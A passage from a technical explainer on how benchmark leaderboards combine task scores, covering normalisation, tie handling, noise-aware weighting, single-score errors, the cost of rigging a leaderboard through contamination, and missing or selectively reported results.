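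But standardising still gives the saturated task as much weight as the other one. In the table of four models, the standard deviations are 0.11 and 11.2 points. Standardising turns A's scores into +1.34 and −1.34, and B's into +0.45 and −0.45. C's and D's scores also cancel, so all four models average 0 and tie, as they do with ranks. In a real re-test, most of the measured spread on the saturated task would be noise, and standardising would magnify it until it counted as much as the 30-point range on the other task.

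Min-max scaling, which sets the worst score on each task to 0 and the best to 1, has a similar effect. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026) uses it to combine results from 12 sets of brain recordings. On one set, the 58 configurations tested score between 0.231 and 0.294, and on another between 0.595 and 0.778. After scaling, a difference of 0.01 on the first set counts 2.9 times as much as on the second. The narrower range may reflect small but real differences, or it may be mostly noise, but the scaling is the same in either case. Paruolo and colleagues point out that min-max scaling also leaves the variances unequal, while standardising can work badly when scores are very skewed or have long tails.

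If all scores on a task are identical, standardising them would divide by zero. *DrugSAGE* (2026), which combines results from drug-discovery tasks, adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this. A constant much smaller than the noise does not help when the scores are close together but not identical. *DrugSAGE* also replaces the mean and standard deviation with median-based versions, so that one extreme score has less effect.

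Fixed reference points avoid magnifying small gaps. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe the formula that BIG-bench uses:

rescaled score = (score − low) / (high − low)

Here "low" can be the score from random guessing and "high" the maximum possible score. The formula doesn't use the spread of the models' scores, so the gaps on a saturated task stay small. Tasks without a maximum need another upper reference. For example, *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) uses the score that counts as success on each robot-control task. The Atari results show the limits of this approach, since a few systems may score far above the reference.

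### Ties and near-ties

Ties reduce a task's weight in the rank average. If tied models share the average of their positions, the variance of the ranks becomes:

variance of ranks = (M² − 1)/12 − Σ(g³ − g) / (12M)

The sum runs over the groups of tied models, and g is the number of models in a group. If every model ties, the variance is 0 and the task has no effect on the order. In VTAB's results for models trained on the full data sets, 14 of 18 models score 100.0% on a task that involves predicting the position of a shape. The tie reduces the variance of the ranks from 26.9 to 14.3. Reporting scores to one more decimal place might break the tie and restore some of the task's lost weight, without any change in the models.

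Zhai and colleagues tried treating near-ties as ties, by sorting accuracies into buckets 1% wide and giving every model in a bucket the same rank. Dehghani and colleagues later listed this rule among the alternatives to averaging scores. Its effect depends on where the buckets begin. In the table of four models, buckets that begin at whole percentages put A and B together at 98% or above, and C and D together below 98%. B and D then tie for first place with an average rank of 2.25, ahead of A and C with 2.75. But B's score of 98.0 lies on a boundary, so even slight noise can move it into the lower bucket. Buckets that begin at half percentages put all four models together, and the order becomes D, C, B, A, the same as under the score average.

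In VTAB's own results, the bucketing rule made a difference mainly where many scores were near 100%. With full training data, Kendall's τ between the rank average and the score average was 0.925 without buckets and 0.957 with them. With only 1,000 training examples per task, where fewer models were near the maximum, τ rose only from 0.873 to 0.877. These figures measure agreement with the score average, so they are weak evidence of stability under a re-test. The researchers also added noise with a standard deviation of 1 point to the accuracies before ranking. Agreement with the score average stayed almost the same, at 0.926 with full data and 0.874 with 1,000 examples. VTAB has many tasks and models of very different quality, so noise in a few near-ties probably had little effect on the overall order.

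A tie rule can use the noise measured on each task instead of fixed boundaries. Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) do this in *MarathonTS*, a benchmark of methods for generating long time series, where they estimate the noise from repeated runs with different random seeds. A method's rank is 1, plus the number of methods that beat it by more than the noise, plus half the number of other methods whose scores are within the noise of its own. In their example, three methods score 1.2, 0.6 and 0.0 and the noise is 1. The middle method ties with both others, but the first beats the third, so the ranks are 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

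With a noise of 0.44 points, this rule gives all four models in the table a rank of 2.5 on the saturated task, and D comes first overall. Noise can still push the gap between two models across the threshold, but each model then moves by half a place instead of a whole one.

In the main run of MarathonTS, 28.5% of the compared pairs tied under the rule. The leaderboard was still close to the one from ordinary ranks, with a τ of 0.97. Three methods changed places, one by three positions, and all three methods belong to the authors' own company. The team had fixed the rule before the run.

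### Weights that take noise into account

The best weights depend on how far apart the models are on each task relative to the noise. Let A's true lead over B on task t be d(t), let the measured gap have a standard error of e(t), and let the noise be independent between tasks. If each task gets a weight w(t), then:

flip probability = Φ(−Σ w(t)d(t) / √(Σ w(t)²e(t)²))

This is smallest when w(t) is proportional to d(t)/e(t)². A task with no true difference should get no weight however precise it is, and doubling a task's noise should cut its weight to a quarter.

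If we use each task's spread in the table of four models as the typical size of d(t), the best weight for the other task is about eight times that for the saturated one. The score average gives both a weight of 1, which does little harm because the gaps on the saturated task are so small. After standardising, the other task should get about 800 times as much weight as the saturated one, but a standardised average still gives both a weight of 1. For the video game with no true difference, the best weight is 0, but the score average gives it a weight of 1 and so includes its error of 400 points. Neither the score average nor the rank average uses e(t), so each can perform badly on some benchmarks.

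Weighting tasks only by their precision can be worse than weighting them equally. In a small example from Longjohn and colleagues, two models answer tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. A's true accuracy is 50% on every task. B's is 52.5% on the shortest task and 50% on the other two. With independent sampling errors, the score average wrongly puts A ahead about 31% of the time, and the rank average does so about 40% of the time. Weights proportional to 1/e(t)² put A ahead 48% of the time, because they give very little weight to the shortest task, the only one on which the models differ.

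Experiments on small language models also suggest that spread and noise need to be considered together. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used DataDecide, an existing suite of models trained on 25 collections of text, to check how often a benchmark ranked small models in the same order as larger models trained on the same collections. The paper defined signal as the difference between the best and worst scores, and noise as the variation between the last few saved versions of one model during training, both relative to the average score. Neither quantity alone predicted how well a benchmark preserved the order, but their ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks.

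Heineman and colleagues then ranked the subtasks of MMLU by this ratio. The top 16 preserved the order of more pairs than the full set did, by 2.6 percentage points. A plain average over many tasks sometimes did badly. When they scored 30 benchmarks by the probability that models gave to the correct answers, the average of all 30 preserved the order of 68.9% of pairs, while most of the individual benchmarks they listed reached more than 80%. They did not test why, but a few noisy tasks with large gaps could have this effect. They measured noise from training, so the figures may not apply to noise from questions or prompts.

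Good weights are hard to find. The true gaps are unknown, and any estimate of them comes from the same noisy scores. The best weights also differ between pairs of models, while a leaderboard normally uses one set for all of them. If the tasks measure different skills, changing the weights also changes what the leaderboard measures, not just how stable it is. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) derives weights that combine noise with the value of each skill and how easily developers can improve it, but these weights are meant to steer developers' effort.

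Taking noise into account can considerably change the top of a leaderboard. *AI Cartography* (2026) estimated a single general ability for each model, giving more weight to precise results, and compared the resulting ranking with the reported leaderboard. Kendall's τ between the two was 0.66. About 90% of the models in the original top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%. There was no independent measure of ability to show which ranking was more accurate.

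### Graders who use the scale differently

Some distortions are too irregular for rescaling to remove. One grader's 0.2 may mean the same as another's 0.1, while the first grader's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that scores contain usable information beyond the ranking, even if we know only that each grader gives better work a higher score.

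In the simplest case Wang and Shah study, two graders each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither grader compares the items, so a method based on rankings can only guess and is right half the time. Picking the item with the higher score may do no better. If one grader always scores between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, the second grader's item always wins, but it is the better one only half the time. Wang and Shah proved that no deterministic rule beats guessing for every possible pair of graders.

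A rule that uses some randomness does better than guessing. It picks the item with the higher score with probability (1 + w)/2, where w grows with the gap between the two scores, for example w = gap/(1 + gap). Suppose the items are truly worth 0.8 and 0.3, and each grader scores one of them. The first grader reports true values, and the second adds 1. If the first grader gets the better item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3. The worse item scores 0.5 higher, so the rule picks correctly with probability 1/3. If the second grader gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3. The better item now scores 1.5 higher, so the rule picks correctly with probability 0.8. If the two assignments are equally likely, the rule is right 56.7% of the time.

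This works for any graders who give better work higher scores. Swapping the items between the graders can change which item scores higher, but when it does, the gap is always larger when the better item is ahead. A rule that gives large gaps more weight than small ones is therefore right more than half the time.

Wang and Shah extended the result to longer lists, with each grader scoring one random pair of items. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, their method recovers the exact order more often than any method that uses only the rankings. The proof does not support ordinary score averaging. When one group of graders scores one item and a second group scores another, neither the mean nor the median is guaranteed to beat guessing for every possible set of graders, however many there are.

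The protection also adds errors when the graders are accurate. In a simulation with two graders who both reported true values, the randomised rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while always picking the higher score made none. When one grader added 1 to every score, the randomised rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, and always picking the higher score did no better than guessing.

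The method helps only when graders see different items. If every grader scored every item without noise, each grader's ranking would already be the true order. The method therefore doesn't help a benchmark where every model takes every task, but it might help one that sends each model's answers to a few randomly chosen graders.

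## How much damage can one wrong score do?

Measurement noise usually moves a score by a few points, but a crashed run or a faulty grading program can move it by fifty or more. In July 2024 the user invalid-access asked in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* why the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models on the Hugging Face website, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct only 2.72 points out of 100 on hard mathematics problems. When ChuckMcSneed questioned another model's low mathematics score in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the leaderboard's staff explained that the grading program counted only answers given in one fixed sentence, so a right answer in any other wording scored zero.

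Hugging Face later replaced the program and re-scored all 3,751 models. According to its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), scores on this one task rose by an average of 4.66 points. The gains varied widely, with the scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripling and those of Qwen models more than doubling. The top four models on the overall leaderboard kept their positions, while many others rose by 200 places or more.

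Gross errors are hard to spot because a wrong score looks like any other score. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-graded saved results from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents deal with simulated customers. The grading program misidentified the type of four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points, but it still finished and printed a score for each. On another leaderboard, HAL, only 51% of one scaffold's attempts at an airline customer-service benchmark had reached the grader, and the leaderboard had recorded the rest as failures. Grading them raised the scaffold's accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed its 13-point gap with another scaffold. Among the 27 archived runs of the two scaffolds, full grading reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs.

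### The most that one cell can change

Let one of model A's T scores be wrong, while every other score in the table is right. Write R for the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores, which is 100 for percentages. The largest possible changes are:

| | Score average | Rank average |
|---|---|---|
| A's own average | R/T points | (M − 1)/T places |
| Any other model's average | 0 | 1/T places |
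| A's lead over another model | R/T points | M/T places |
| B's lead over C | 0 | 1/T places |

Under the score average, the error changes one of the T scores in A's mean by at most R. Under the rank average, A can fall at most M − 1 places on the task, from first to last, and each model it drops past moves up one place. A's lead over a rival on that task can therefore shrink by up to M places, M − 1 from A's fall and one from the rival's rise.

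Under the rank average, a wrong score for model A can affect the order of models B and C even when all of their own scores are correct, because moving A below B raises B by one place and may leave C's rank unchanged. The effect is small. Rank totals are whole numbers when no scores are tied, so a change of one place can create or break a tie between B and C but can't reverse a lead.

Under pairwise majority, one wrong score can turn at most one of a model's wins against each opponent into a loss. A 6–4 result becomes 5–5 at worst, however many models there are, and results between other models don't change.

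The damage one wrong score can do to the score average is bounded only if the metric is bounded. An error in a video game score can be any size, while no rank can be worse than M. For percentages, though, the two bounds are the same share of their scales. One wrong cell can lower A's mean score by at most 100/T points and its mean win rate by at most 1/T. So the rank average protects A better only if A's true lead, relative to the possible damage, is larger in mean win rate than in points.

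### A failed run on one of ten tasks

Suppose A's true score is 82% on each of ten tasks and B's is 80%. On the tenth task, A's run crashes and the leaderboard records 0. A's average score drops from 82 to 73.8, which puts B ahead by 6.2 points. A's 2-point leads on the other nine tasks add up to 18 points, so any recorded score below 62 on the tenth would have put B ahead.

Under the rank average, the outcome depends on the number of models, M. Suppose A ranks first and B second on the nine good tasks, but B ranks first and A last on the tenth. A's ranks add up to 9 × 1 + M, and B's to 9 × 2 + 1 = 19. A stays ahead only if M is below 10.

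| Number of models (M) | A's rank average | B's rank average | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | A |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | A |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 | Tie |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1.9 | B |
| 50 | 5.9 | 1.9 | B |

Pairwise majority keeps A ahead of B by nine tasks to one in every row. The crash would not change the median of A's ten scores either.

Ranks protect A less as the number of models, M, grows, because A's fall on the tenth task grows with M while its normal lead over B stays at one place per task. Extra models do less harm if some of them finish between A and B. With k models between the two on each of the nine good tasks, B's ranks add up to 9k + 19, and A stays ahead if M is below 9k + 10. That limit is 10 with no models in between, 19 with one, and 55 with five.

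When many models have close scores, a small error can change a model's rank average as much as a crash does. Suppose M = 20 and A's recorded score on the tenth task is 78 instead of 0. B again has 80, and the other 18 models all score between 78.5 and 79.5. A's score average is 81.6, so it stays first by that measure. But A is still last on the tenth task, so its rank average is 2.9, the same as after the crash, and B leads by rank average.

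### When a whole task is wrong

Some errors affect a whole column of the table. A faulty answer key can misgrade every model, and a contaminated task, whose questions some models have seen in training, inflates those models' scores. At worst, such an error turns one model's largest possible lead over another on that task into the largest possible deficit. This changes the gap between their average scores by 2R/T points and the gap between their average ranks by 2(M − 1)/T places. Under pairwise majority, the task still counts as only one win between the two models.

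*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compares pass rates on five benchmarks before and after removing problems that an audit had flagged as faulty. Removing only the problems with major faults changed the pass rates enough to matter for rankings. However, the reported changes are averages over all models, so they don't show how unevenly the faults affected different models.

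Statisticians often measure robustness by the share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to change the answer. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) adapts this measure to methods that combine several rankings into one. On a benchmark, it is the smallest share of tasks whose rankings an adversary must rewrite to change the leaderboard by a given amount.

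The simplest case is a benchmark on which all tasks agree about the order. Let an adversary rewrite a share ε of them. To swap two neighbours on the leaderboard, the adversary ranks the lower one first and the upper one last. The upper model leads by one place on each honest task and trails by M − 1 places on each corrupted one, so it stays ahead in the rank average if:

1 − ε > (M − 1)ε, or ε < 1/M

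With ten models, corrupting one task in ten is enough to cause a tie, as in the failed-run example. Pairwise majority keeps the right order as long as the adversary corrupts fewer than half of the tasks, however many models there are.

In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) proved that the Borda count and Copeland's method can each withstand a certain share of corrupted rankings, and their guarantees also cover rankings that disagree. Copeland's method orders models by their pairwise majority wins minus their losses. The guaranteed share shrinks as the number of models, M, grows, roughly in proportion to 1/M^1.5 for Borda and 1/M for Copeland. These guarantees are very cautious. For ten models and rankings that agree perfectly, the formulas give 1.8% for Borda and 3.7% for Copeland, while the exact limits are 10% and 50%.

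Most errors are also milder than the worst case. In one simulation, Le Caillec and colleagues replaced 30 of 100 noisy rankings of eight items with the exact reverse of the true order. The Borda ordering still had an average of only 0.91 pairs wrong out of 28, and Copeland's had 0.59. A reversed ranking puts an item one place behind the item it should be directly ahead of, whereas the worst possible ranking for that pair puts it seven places behind.

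Models that are nearly tied are much easier to reorder. Goibert and colleagues illustrate this with the Kemeny ranking, the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the rankings it combines. Suppose almost all the rankings follow one of two orders that differ only in one neighbouring pair. A little corruption can then reverse that pair, but the rest of the order is much harder to change.

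### What it takes to rig a leaderboard

A developer can also create errors on purpose by training a model on the benchmark's own questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues work out the smallest number of tasks a developer must train on to move one target model into first place. In the experiments, the target's score on each of these tasks rises to 1, or 100%. Its other scores and the scores of all other models stay the same.

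Under the score average, the best plan is to train on the tasks where the target has the most room to improve. Let G(1), G(2) and so on be the target's distances from a perfect score, sorted from largest to smallest, and let D be the leader's advantage in the score average. The developer needs the smallest k for which:

G(1) + G(2) + … + G(k) ≥ T × D

For example, suppose the target averages 70% on ten tasks and the leader averages 78%. The target has to gain 10 × 8 = 80 points in total. If it scores 40% on its worst task and 55% on its next worst, perfect scores on those two would add 60 + 45 = 105 points, so training on two tasks is enough.

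The mean win rate is more complicated, because training on one task helps by different amounts against different rivals. Write q(t, B) for the amount by which training on task t closes the gap in win rate between the target and rival B. It includes the target's own rise on that task, plus the small fall in B's win rate if the target overtakes B there. Let x(t) be 1 if the developer trains on task t and 0 otherwise, and let D(B) be B's lead over the target in mean win rate, or 0 if B has no lead. The problem is then:

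minimise x(1) + x(2) + … + x(T)

subject to q(1, B)x(1) + q(2, B)x(2) + … + q(T, B)x(T) ≥ T × D(B), for every rival B

This is called a covering program because the chosen tasks together have to cover every rival's lead. The problem is NP-hard, so no fast method can solve every case unless P = NP. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, since standard software finds the exact answer for tables as large as those of real benchmarks.

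Gordienko and colleagues solved these problems using HELM's results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They used each model in turn as the target.

| | MMLU, score average | MMLU, mean win rate | BIG-Bench Hard, score average | BIG-Bench Hard, mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of tasks needed, all models | 16 | 44.5 | 13 | 22 |
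| Median number needed, top quarter by mean score | 6.5 | 21 | 9 | 18 |
| Models that need at most 5 tasks | 14% | 5% | 0.98% | 0.49% |
| Models that need at most 10 tasks | 32% | 9% | 19% | 3.4% |

For a typical target, rigging the mean win rate takes 78% of the subjects on MMLU and 92% of the tasks on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 28% and 54% for the score average. Rigging pairwise majority takes about half on both benchmarks, with medians of 29 subjects on MMLU and 12 tasks on BIG-Bench Hard.

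A rough calculation with invented figures suggests why the mean win rate is so hard to rig. On a leaderboard with many models and 24 tasks, a model in the middle has a mean win rate of about 0.5, while the leader might have 0.95. Training the middle model on a task raises its win rate there from about 0.5 to 1, so it needs to train on about 0.45 × 24 / 0.5 = 21.6 tasks to catch up. Leaders' mean scores are usually further from the maximum, so catching up on mean score takes fewer tasks. If the leader averages 75% and the middle model 45%, each perfect score adds about 55 points to the middle model's total, and it needs about 30 × 24 / 55 = 13 tasks.

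The medians describe middling models, which few developers would try to lift to first place. Among the strongest quarter of models, a more realistic group, rigging the mean win rate still takes two to three times as many tasks.

The gap between the score average and the mean win rate is much smaller in absolute terms for attacks on at most five tasks. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could reach first place this way under the score average and one under the mean win rate. Both counts include the model already in first place, which needs no training, so no other model could reach first place under the mean win rate. With so few models, the 95% intervals are wide, at 0 to 32% for the score average and 0 to 12% for the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the corresponding counts are 44 and 22 of 4,507 models.

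The results also depend on the assumption that training produces perfect scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* notes that in practice leaked questions may raise scores only partly, and may lower them on other tasks. If training added just 5 points per task, no choice of tasks could close an 8-point gap in average score. But on a task where scores are close together, 5 points might be enough to pass dozens of rivals, so the mean win rate could be easier to rig.

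### Why resistance to rigging says little about noise

Unlike rigging, random noise affects all the models, raising some scores and lowering others. The minimum number of tasks someone would have to rig to change a result doesn't show how likely noise is to have the same effect.

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, compare two elections in which the candidate with the most first places wins. In both, candidate *a* has 50 first places and *b* has 49, so changing one vote can make *a* lose. In the first election, *a*'s 50 supporters all rank *b* second, and any one of them could make *b* win by swapping the two. In the second, they all rank *b* last, so one of them would have to move *b* from the bottom to the top. Small random changes are therefore far more likely to make *a* lose in the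 first election, even though one changed vote is enough in both.

They found similar differences in 38 Formula 1 seasons, where the championship adds up the points drivers earn for their position in each race. In 2007 the champion won by one point. After an average of five random swaps over the season between drivers who finished next to each other, the champion would have lost the title 22% of the time. Across all the seasons, the winner's lead in points correlated at only 0.66 with the amount of random swapping the win could withstand.

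The two kinds of robustness can favour different methods. On BIG-Bench Hard, a typical model needs 12 tasks to win under pairwise majority and 22 under the mean win rate. Yet in simulated elections with ten candidates and 100 voters, Boehmer and colleagues found that winners under Copeland's method, which uses pairwise majorities, tended to be the most robust to random swaps, followed by Borda winners. They added noise directly to the rankings, so the experiment can't include score averaging.

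In a rank average, the size of the lead gives some idea of how well the winner will withstand noise. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) found that Borda winners with a lead of more than 50 points were very robust to random swaps, while those with a lead of less than 10 could be robust or fragile. With 100 voters, these leads equal 0.5 and 0.1 places in the rank average.

The rigging figures also leave out errors that lower the leader's score. If a leader on BIG-Bench Hard should have scored 70% on a task and beaten 98% of the other models, but its run failed and put it last with a score of zero, its mean win rate would fall by 0.98/24, or about 4.1 percentage points. Its average score would fall by 70/24, or about 2.9 points. Either drop could move it out of first place, depending on how close the second model is on that scale.

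## What happens when tasks or single evaluations are missing?

An organiser who discovers a crashed run or a faulty task can delete the affected results. Deleting a whole task is simpler because all the models are still scored on the same tasks. If the organiser deletes only one model's result on a task, the models' averages cover different sets of tasks and are no longer directly comparable.

### Dropping a task for every model

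Let d(j) be A's advantage over B on task j, in points for the score average or in places for the rank average. Let D be the sum of these advantages over all tasks, and suppose A is ahead, so that D is positive. Without task j, A's total advantage is D − d(j). Dropping the task therefore reverses the two models exactly when:

d(j) > D

If d(j) equals D, they tie. The condition means that A is behind B on the other tasks combined. It is exact for both averages, because dropping a task for everyone does not change the ranks on the other tasks.

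In the first section's table of models A, B and C, A scores 20 points higher than B on task 1 and 2 points lower on each of tasks 2 and 3. A therefore leads B by 16 points in total and has the higher average score, but dropping task 1 puts B first. B already leads A by average rank, because it places one rank below A on task 1, one above on task 2 and two above on task 3. Dropping task 3 produces a tie, and no single deletion puts A ahead.

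Either average can be the fragile one. The next table shows A's advantages over B on two made-up benchmarks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark, points | +30 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −10 | +23 |
| First benchmark, places | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| Second benchmark, points | +1 | +10 | +10 | −2 | −2 | +17 |
| Second benchmark, places | +9 | +1 | +1 | −2 | −2 | +7 |

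Removing one task can reverse a lead in average score that depends on one wide margin, or a lead in average rank that depends on one task with crowded scores. On the first benchmark, A leads by 23 points because of a very large margin on task 1, and without that task it trails by 7. It would still lead in places, because no task contributes more than one of the three places in its lead. On the second benchmark, eight other models finish between A and B on task 1, so a 1-point margin there counts for nine places. Without that task, A trails by two places, although it still leads by 16 points.

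Dropping several tasks works the same way, with their advantages added together. Of the ten ways to drop two of the five tasks, three reverse the ranking by average score on the first benchmark, and none reverses the ranking by average rank. On the second benchmark, one reverses the ranking by average score, while two reverse the ranking by average rank and two more leave it tied. Colombo et al. and Perlitz et al. both re-ranked real systems on subsets of tasks.

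No task can contribute more than R points or M − 1 places to one model's total lead over another, where R is again the range of possible scores. A lead of more than R/T in the score average, or (M − 1)/T in the rank average, therefore survives the deletion of any one task. These thresholds are 10 points for ten tasks scored in percentages and 0.9 places for ten tasks with ten models. Few leaders are that far ahead of the second model, so the outcome usually depends on the leader's advantage on each task. Pairwise majority is safer because dropping a task removes at most one win, which can turn a 5–4 result into a tie but can't reverse it.

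### Averaging the scores that exist

Suppose nobody ran model A on the third of three tasks.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | – | 75.0 |
| B | 82 | 72 | 30 | 61.3 |

B won both of the tasks they share, yet A leads by 13.7 points because it skipped the hard one. The difficulty of the tasks cancels out on a complete table, but not on one with gaps. If each task raises or lowers all scores by a fixed number of points, which we can call its effect, then:

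expected gap between A and B = difference in ability + (mean effect of A's tasks − mean effect of B's tasks)

Adding questions to each task makes the scores more precise but does not reduce the second term, which can be large. Hardy and colleagues estimate that differences between benchmarks account for about 26% of the variation in AI agents' results, and differences between tasks within a benchmark for another 33%. Lasting differences between models account for only about 3%.

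This also creates a bad incentive, because leaving out a task raises a model's average whenever the model would score below its own average on that task, even if it would have beaten every other model there.

The obvious repairs all have drawbacks. Comparing A and B only on the tasks they share gives B the lead, 77 to 75, but on a long leaderboard there may be few tasks that every model has taken. Counting the gap as zero gives A an average of 50, which also puts B first. But if A would have scored 40 on task 3, its full average would be 63.3 and it should rank first. A third option is to fill the gap with the average score of the models that did take the task. Here that is B's 30, which gives A an average of 60. This assumes that A is an average model on that task, so it lowers the averages of strong models and raises those of weak ones.

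### Averaging the ranks that exist

Ranks remove the effect of task difficulty, because some model comes first on even the hardest task. In the example above, B ranks first on all three tasks and A ranks second on the two it was evaluated on, so averaging the available ranks gives the right order. But a model's rank on a task depends on which other models were evaluated on it.

When scores are missing, average rank and mean win rate can disagree because tasks may have different numbers of entrants. For example, on a leaderboard with 21 models, model A enters only two tasks, each with three entrants, and comes last in both. Model B enters two other tasks, which every model except A has taken, and comes fourth in both. A's average rank is 3 and B's is 4, so A places above B even though it beat no other model. Mean win rate avoids this error, giving A a score of 0 and B a score of 16/19, or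 0.84.

The strength of the entrants can distort both measures. In the next table, all three tasks are equally hard, and each model gets the same score on every task it is tested on. Ranks are in parentheses.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of available ranks | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 (1) | 90 (1) | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Q | 85 (2) | 85 (2) | – | 2.0 | 0.71 |
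| A | 80 (3) | 80 (3) | – | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| B | 70 (4) | – | 70 (1) | 2.5 | 0.57 |
| S | 60 (5) | – | 60 (2) | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| T | 50 (6) | – | 50 (3) | 4.5 | 0.00 |

A is better than B and beat it on the only task they share. But A's other task was against the two strongest models and B's was against the two weakest, so B comes out ahead on both measures. The score average correctly puts A ahead, 80 to 70. If task 3 were 25 points easier, though, B would average 82.5 and the score average would also put B ahead.

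When one model is missing a score, the gap between two other models' rank averages can also change, even if those two have scores on every task. If C's score on task 3 were missing from the small table in the first section, A would move up from third to second on that task, and B's lead over A would shrink from 0.67 places to 0.33. The score averages of A and B would not change.

### Gaps by chance and gaps by choice

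Some gaps have nothing to do with how well the model would have done, as when the budget runs out or a server fails. If the gaps fall at random, the available scores give the right average over many possible patterns of gaps, but any one pattern adds an error. For a model that lacks k of its T scores:

added standard error = S × √(k / (T(T − k)))

Here S is the standard deviation of the model's own scores from task to task. If two of ten tasks are missing at random and S is 20 points, the added error is 3.2 points. Sampling error from 1,000 questions per task, at the 1.265 points per task used earlier, adds 0.4 points to a ten-task average, about one-eighth as much.

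The formula also holds for ranks, with S measured in places, if the set of entrants on each task stays nearly the same. A model that scores 90 on one task and 30 on another may well come second on both, so its ranks often vary much less than its scores. This gives ranks an advantage when gaps are random and tasks differ widely in difficulty.

Other gaps exist because a developer saw a poor result and left it out. The missing scores then tend to be worse than the published ones, and neither averaging scores nor averaging ranks corrects for this. Suppose ten equally good models are tested on ten tasks, so that chance alone determines the ranks. Each model's expected average rank is 5.5, and omitting five of its results at random doesn't change that. If its developer publishes only the best five, the expected average falls to about 3.2.

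Counting every missing result as last place would remove the reward for hiding results. The selective developer's model would then have an average rank of about 6.6, worse than with full reporting. But the same rule would also worsen the average rank of a good model that nobody had the money to test.

### Filling in incomplete rankings

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) proposes a way to use the Borda count on a table with gaps. It treats each incomplete ranking as an average of all the complete rankings consistent with it. The method has four steps.

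1. On each task, rank the models that took it.
2. Consider every complete ranking of all M models that keeps those models in the same order. If X beat Y and nobody tested Z, there are three: Z, X, Y; X, Z, Y; and X, Y, Z.
3. For each pair of models, record the share of these rankings in which the first is above the second. X is above Y in all three, X is above Z in two, and Z is above Y in two. Two untested models get a share of one half each.
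4. Add the shares up over all tasks and opponents, and sort the models by their totals, as in an ordinary Borda count.

There is no need to write out all the complete rankings. Suppose k models took the task. An untested model is equally likely to fall into any of the k + 1 gaps above, between and below them. For the tested model in place r, r of those gaps lie above it, so each of the M − k untested models finishes above it with probability r/(k + 1). This gives:

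expected place of a tested model = r + (M − k) × r/(k + 1) = r(M + 1)/(k + 1)

expected place of an untested model = (M + 1)/2

In the example with X, Y and Z, the expected places are 1.33 for X, 2 for Z and 2.67 for Y.

The method corrects for the number of entrants. On the leaderboard with 21 models, A's last place out of three now counts as place 16.5, and B's fourth place out of twenty counts as place 4.2. If the tasks they missed count as place 11, A averages 13.8 and B averages 7.6, so B ranks ahead of A, as it should.

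The method doesn't correct for the strength of the entrants, because it treats all possible complete rankings of a task as equally likely, even when other tasks show that some models are much stronger than others. In the table with six models, A's expected places are 3, 5.25 and 3.5, averaging 3.92, and B's are 4, 3.5 and 1.75, averaging 3.08, so B still ranks ahead of A.

Selective reporting also still helps the developer, though less. The developer who published the best five of ten results would get an average place of about 4.4, because the hidden results count as 5.5 each. That is worse than 3.2 but better than the roughly 5.6 that the equally good rivals would get.

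Himmi and colleagues show how both approaches handle very sparse data with an example from XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. The example has ten models and four groups of tasks, and 18 of the 40 cells are missing. Averaging the available scores gives first place to a model with only one result, 92.6 on sentence retrieval, where scores are generally high and two other models beat it. One of those two has the best result in all three task groups it entered, but its average is only 86.8 because one of the groups is harder. The fill-in method puts this model first. But it also puts a model with no results in sixth place, above four tested models, because it treats an untested model as average everywhere. A leaderboard would do better to leave such a model out until it has some results.

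### What random deletion experiments found

Himmi and colleagues tested the fill-in method by randomly deleting a growing share of scores from the GLUE (105 systems, nine tasks), SuperGLUE (24 systems, ten tasks) and XTREME (15 systems) leaderboards. They used Kendall's τ to compare each method's ordering on the remaining scores with its ordering on the full table. Overall, τ was more than 0.1 higher for the fill-in method than for averaging the available scores.

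They found the same advantage on a much larger collection of results for systems that write text, with over 131 million scores on individual examples. They deleted all of a system's scores on a task at once, as happens when nobody has run the system on that task. On one of these datasets, they also varied the number of systems and tasks while deleting 70 to 90% of the data, and the results stayed similar.

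Once data was missing, the two methods gave very different orderings. Averaged over different shares of missing data, the τ between them was 0.17 on GLUE, 0.33 on SuperGLUE and 0.26 on XTREME.

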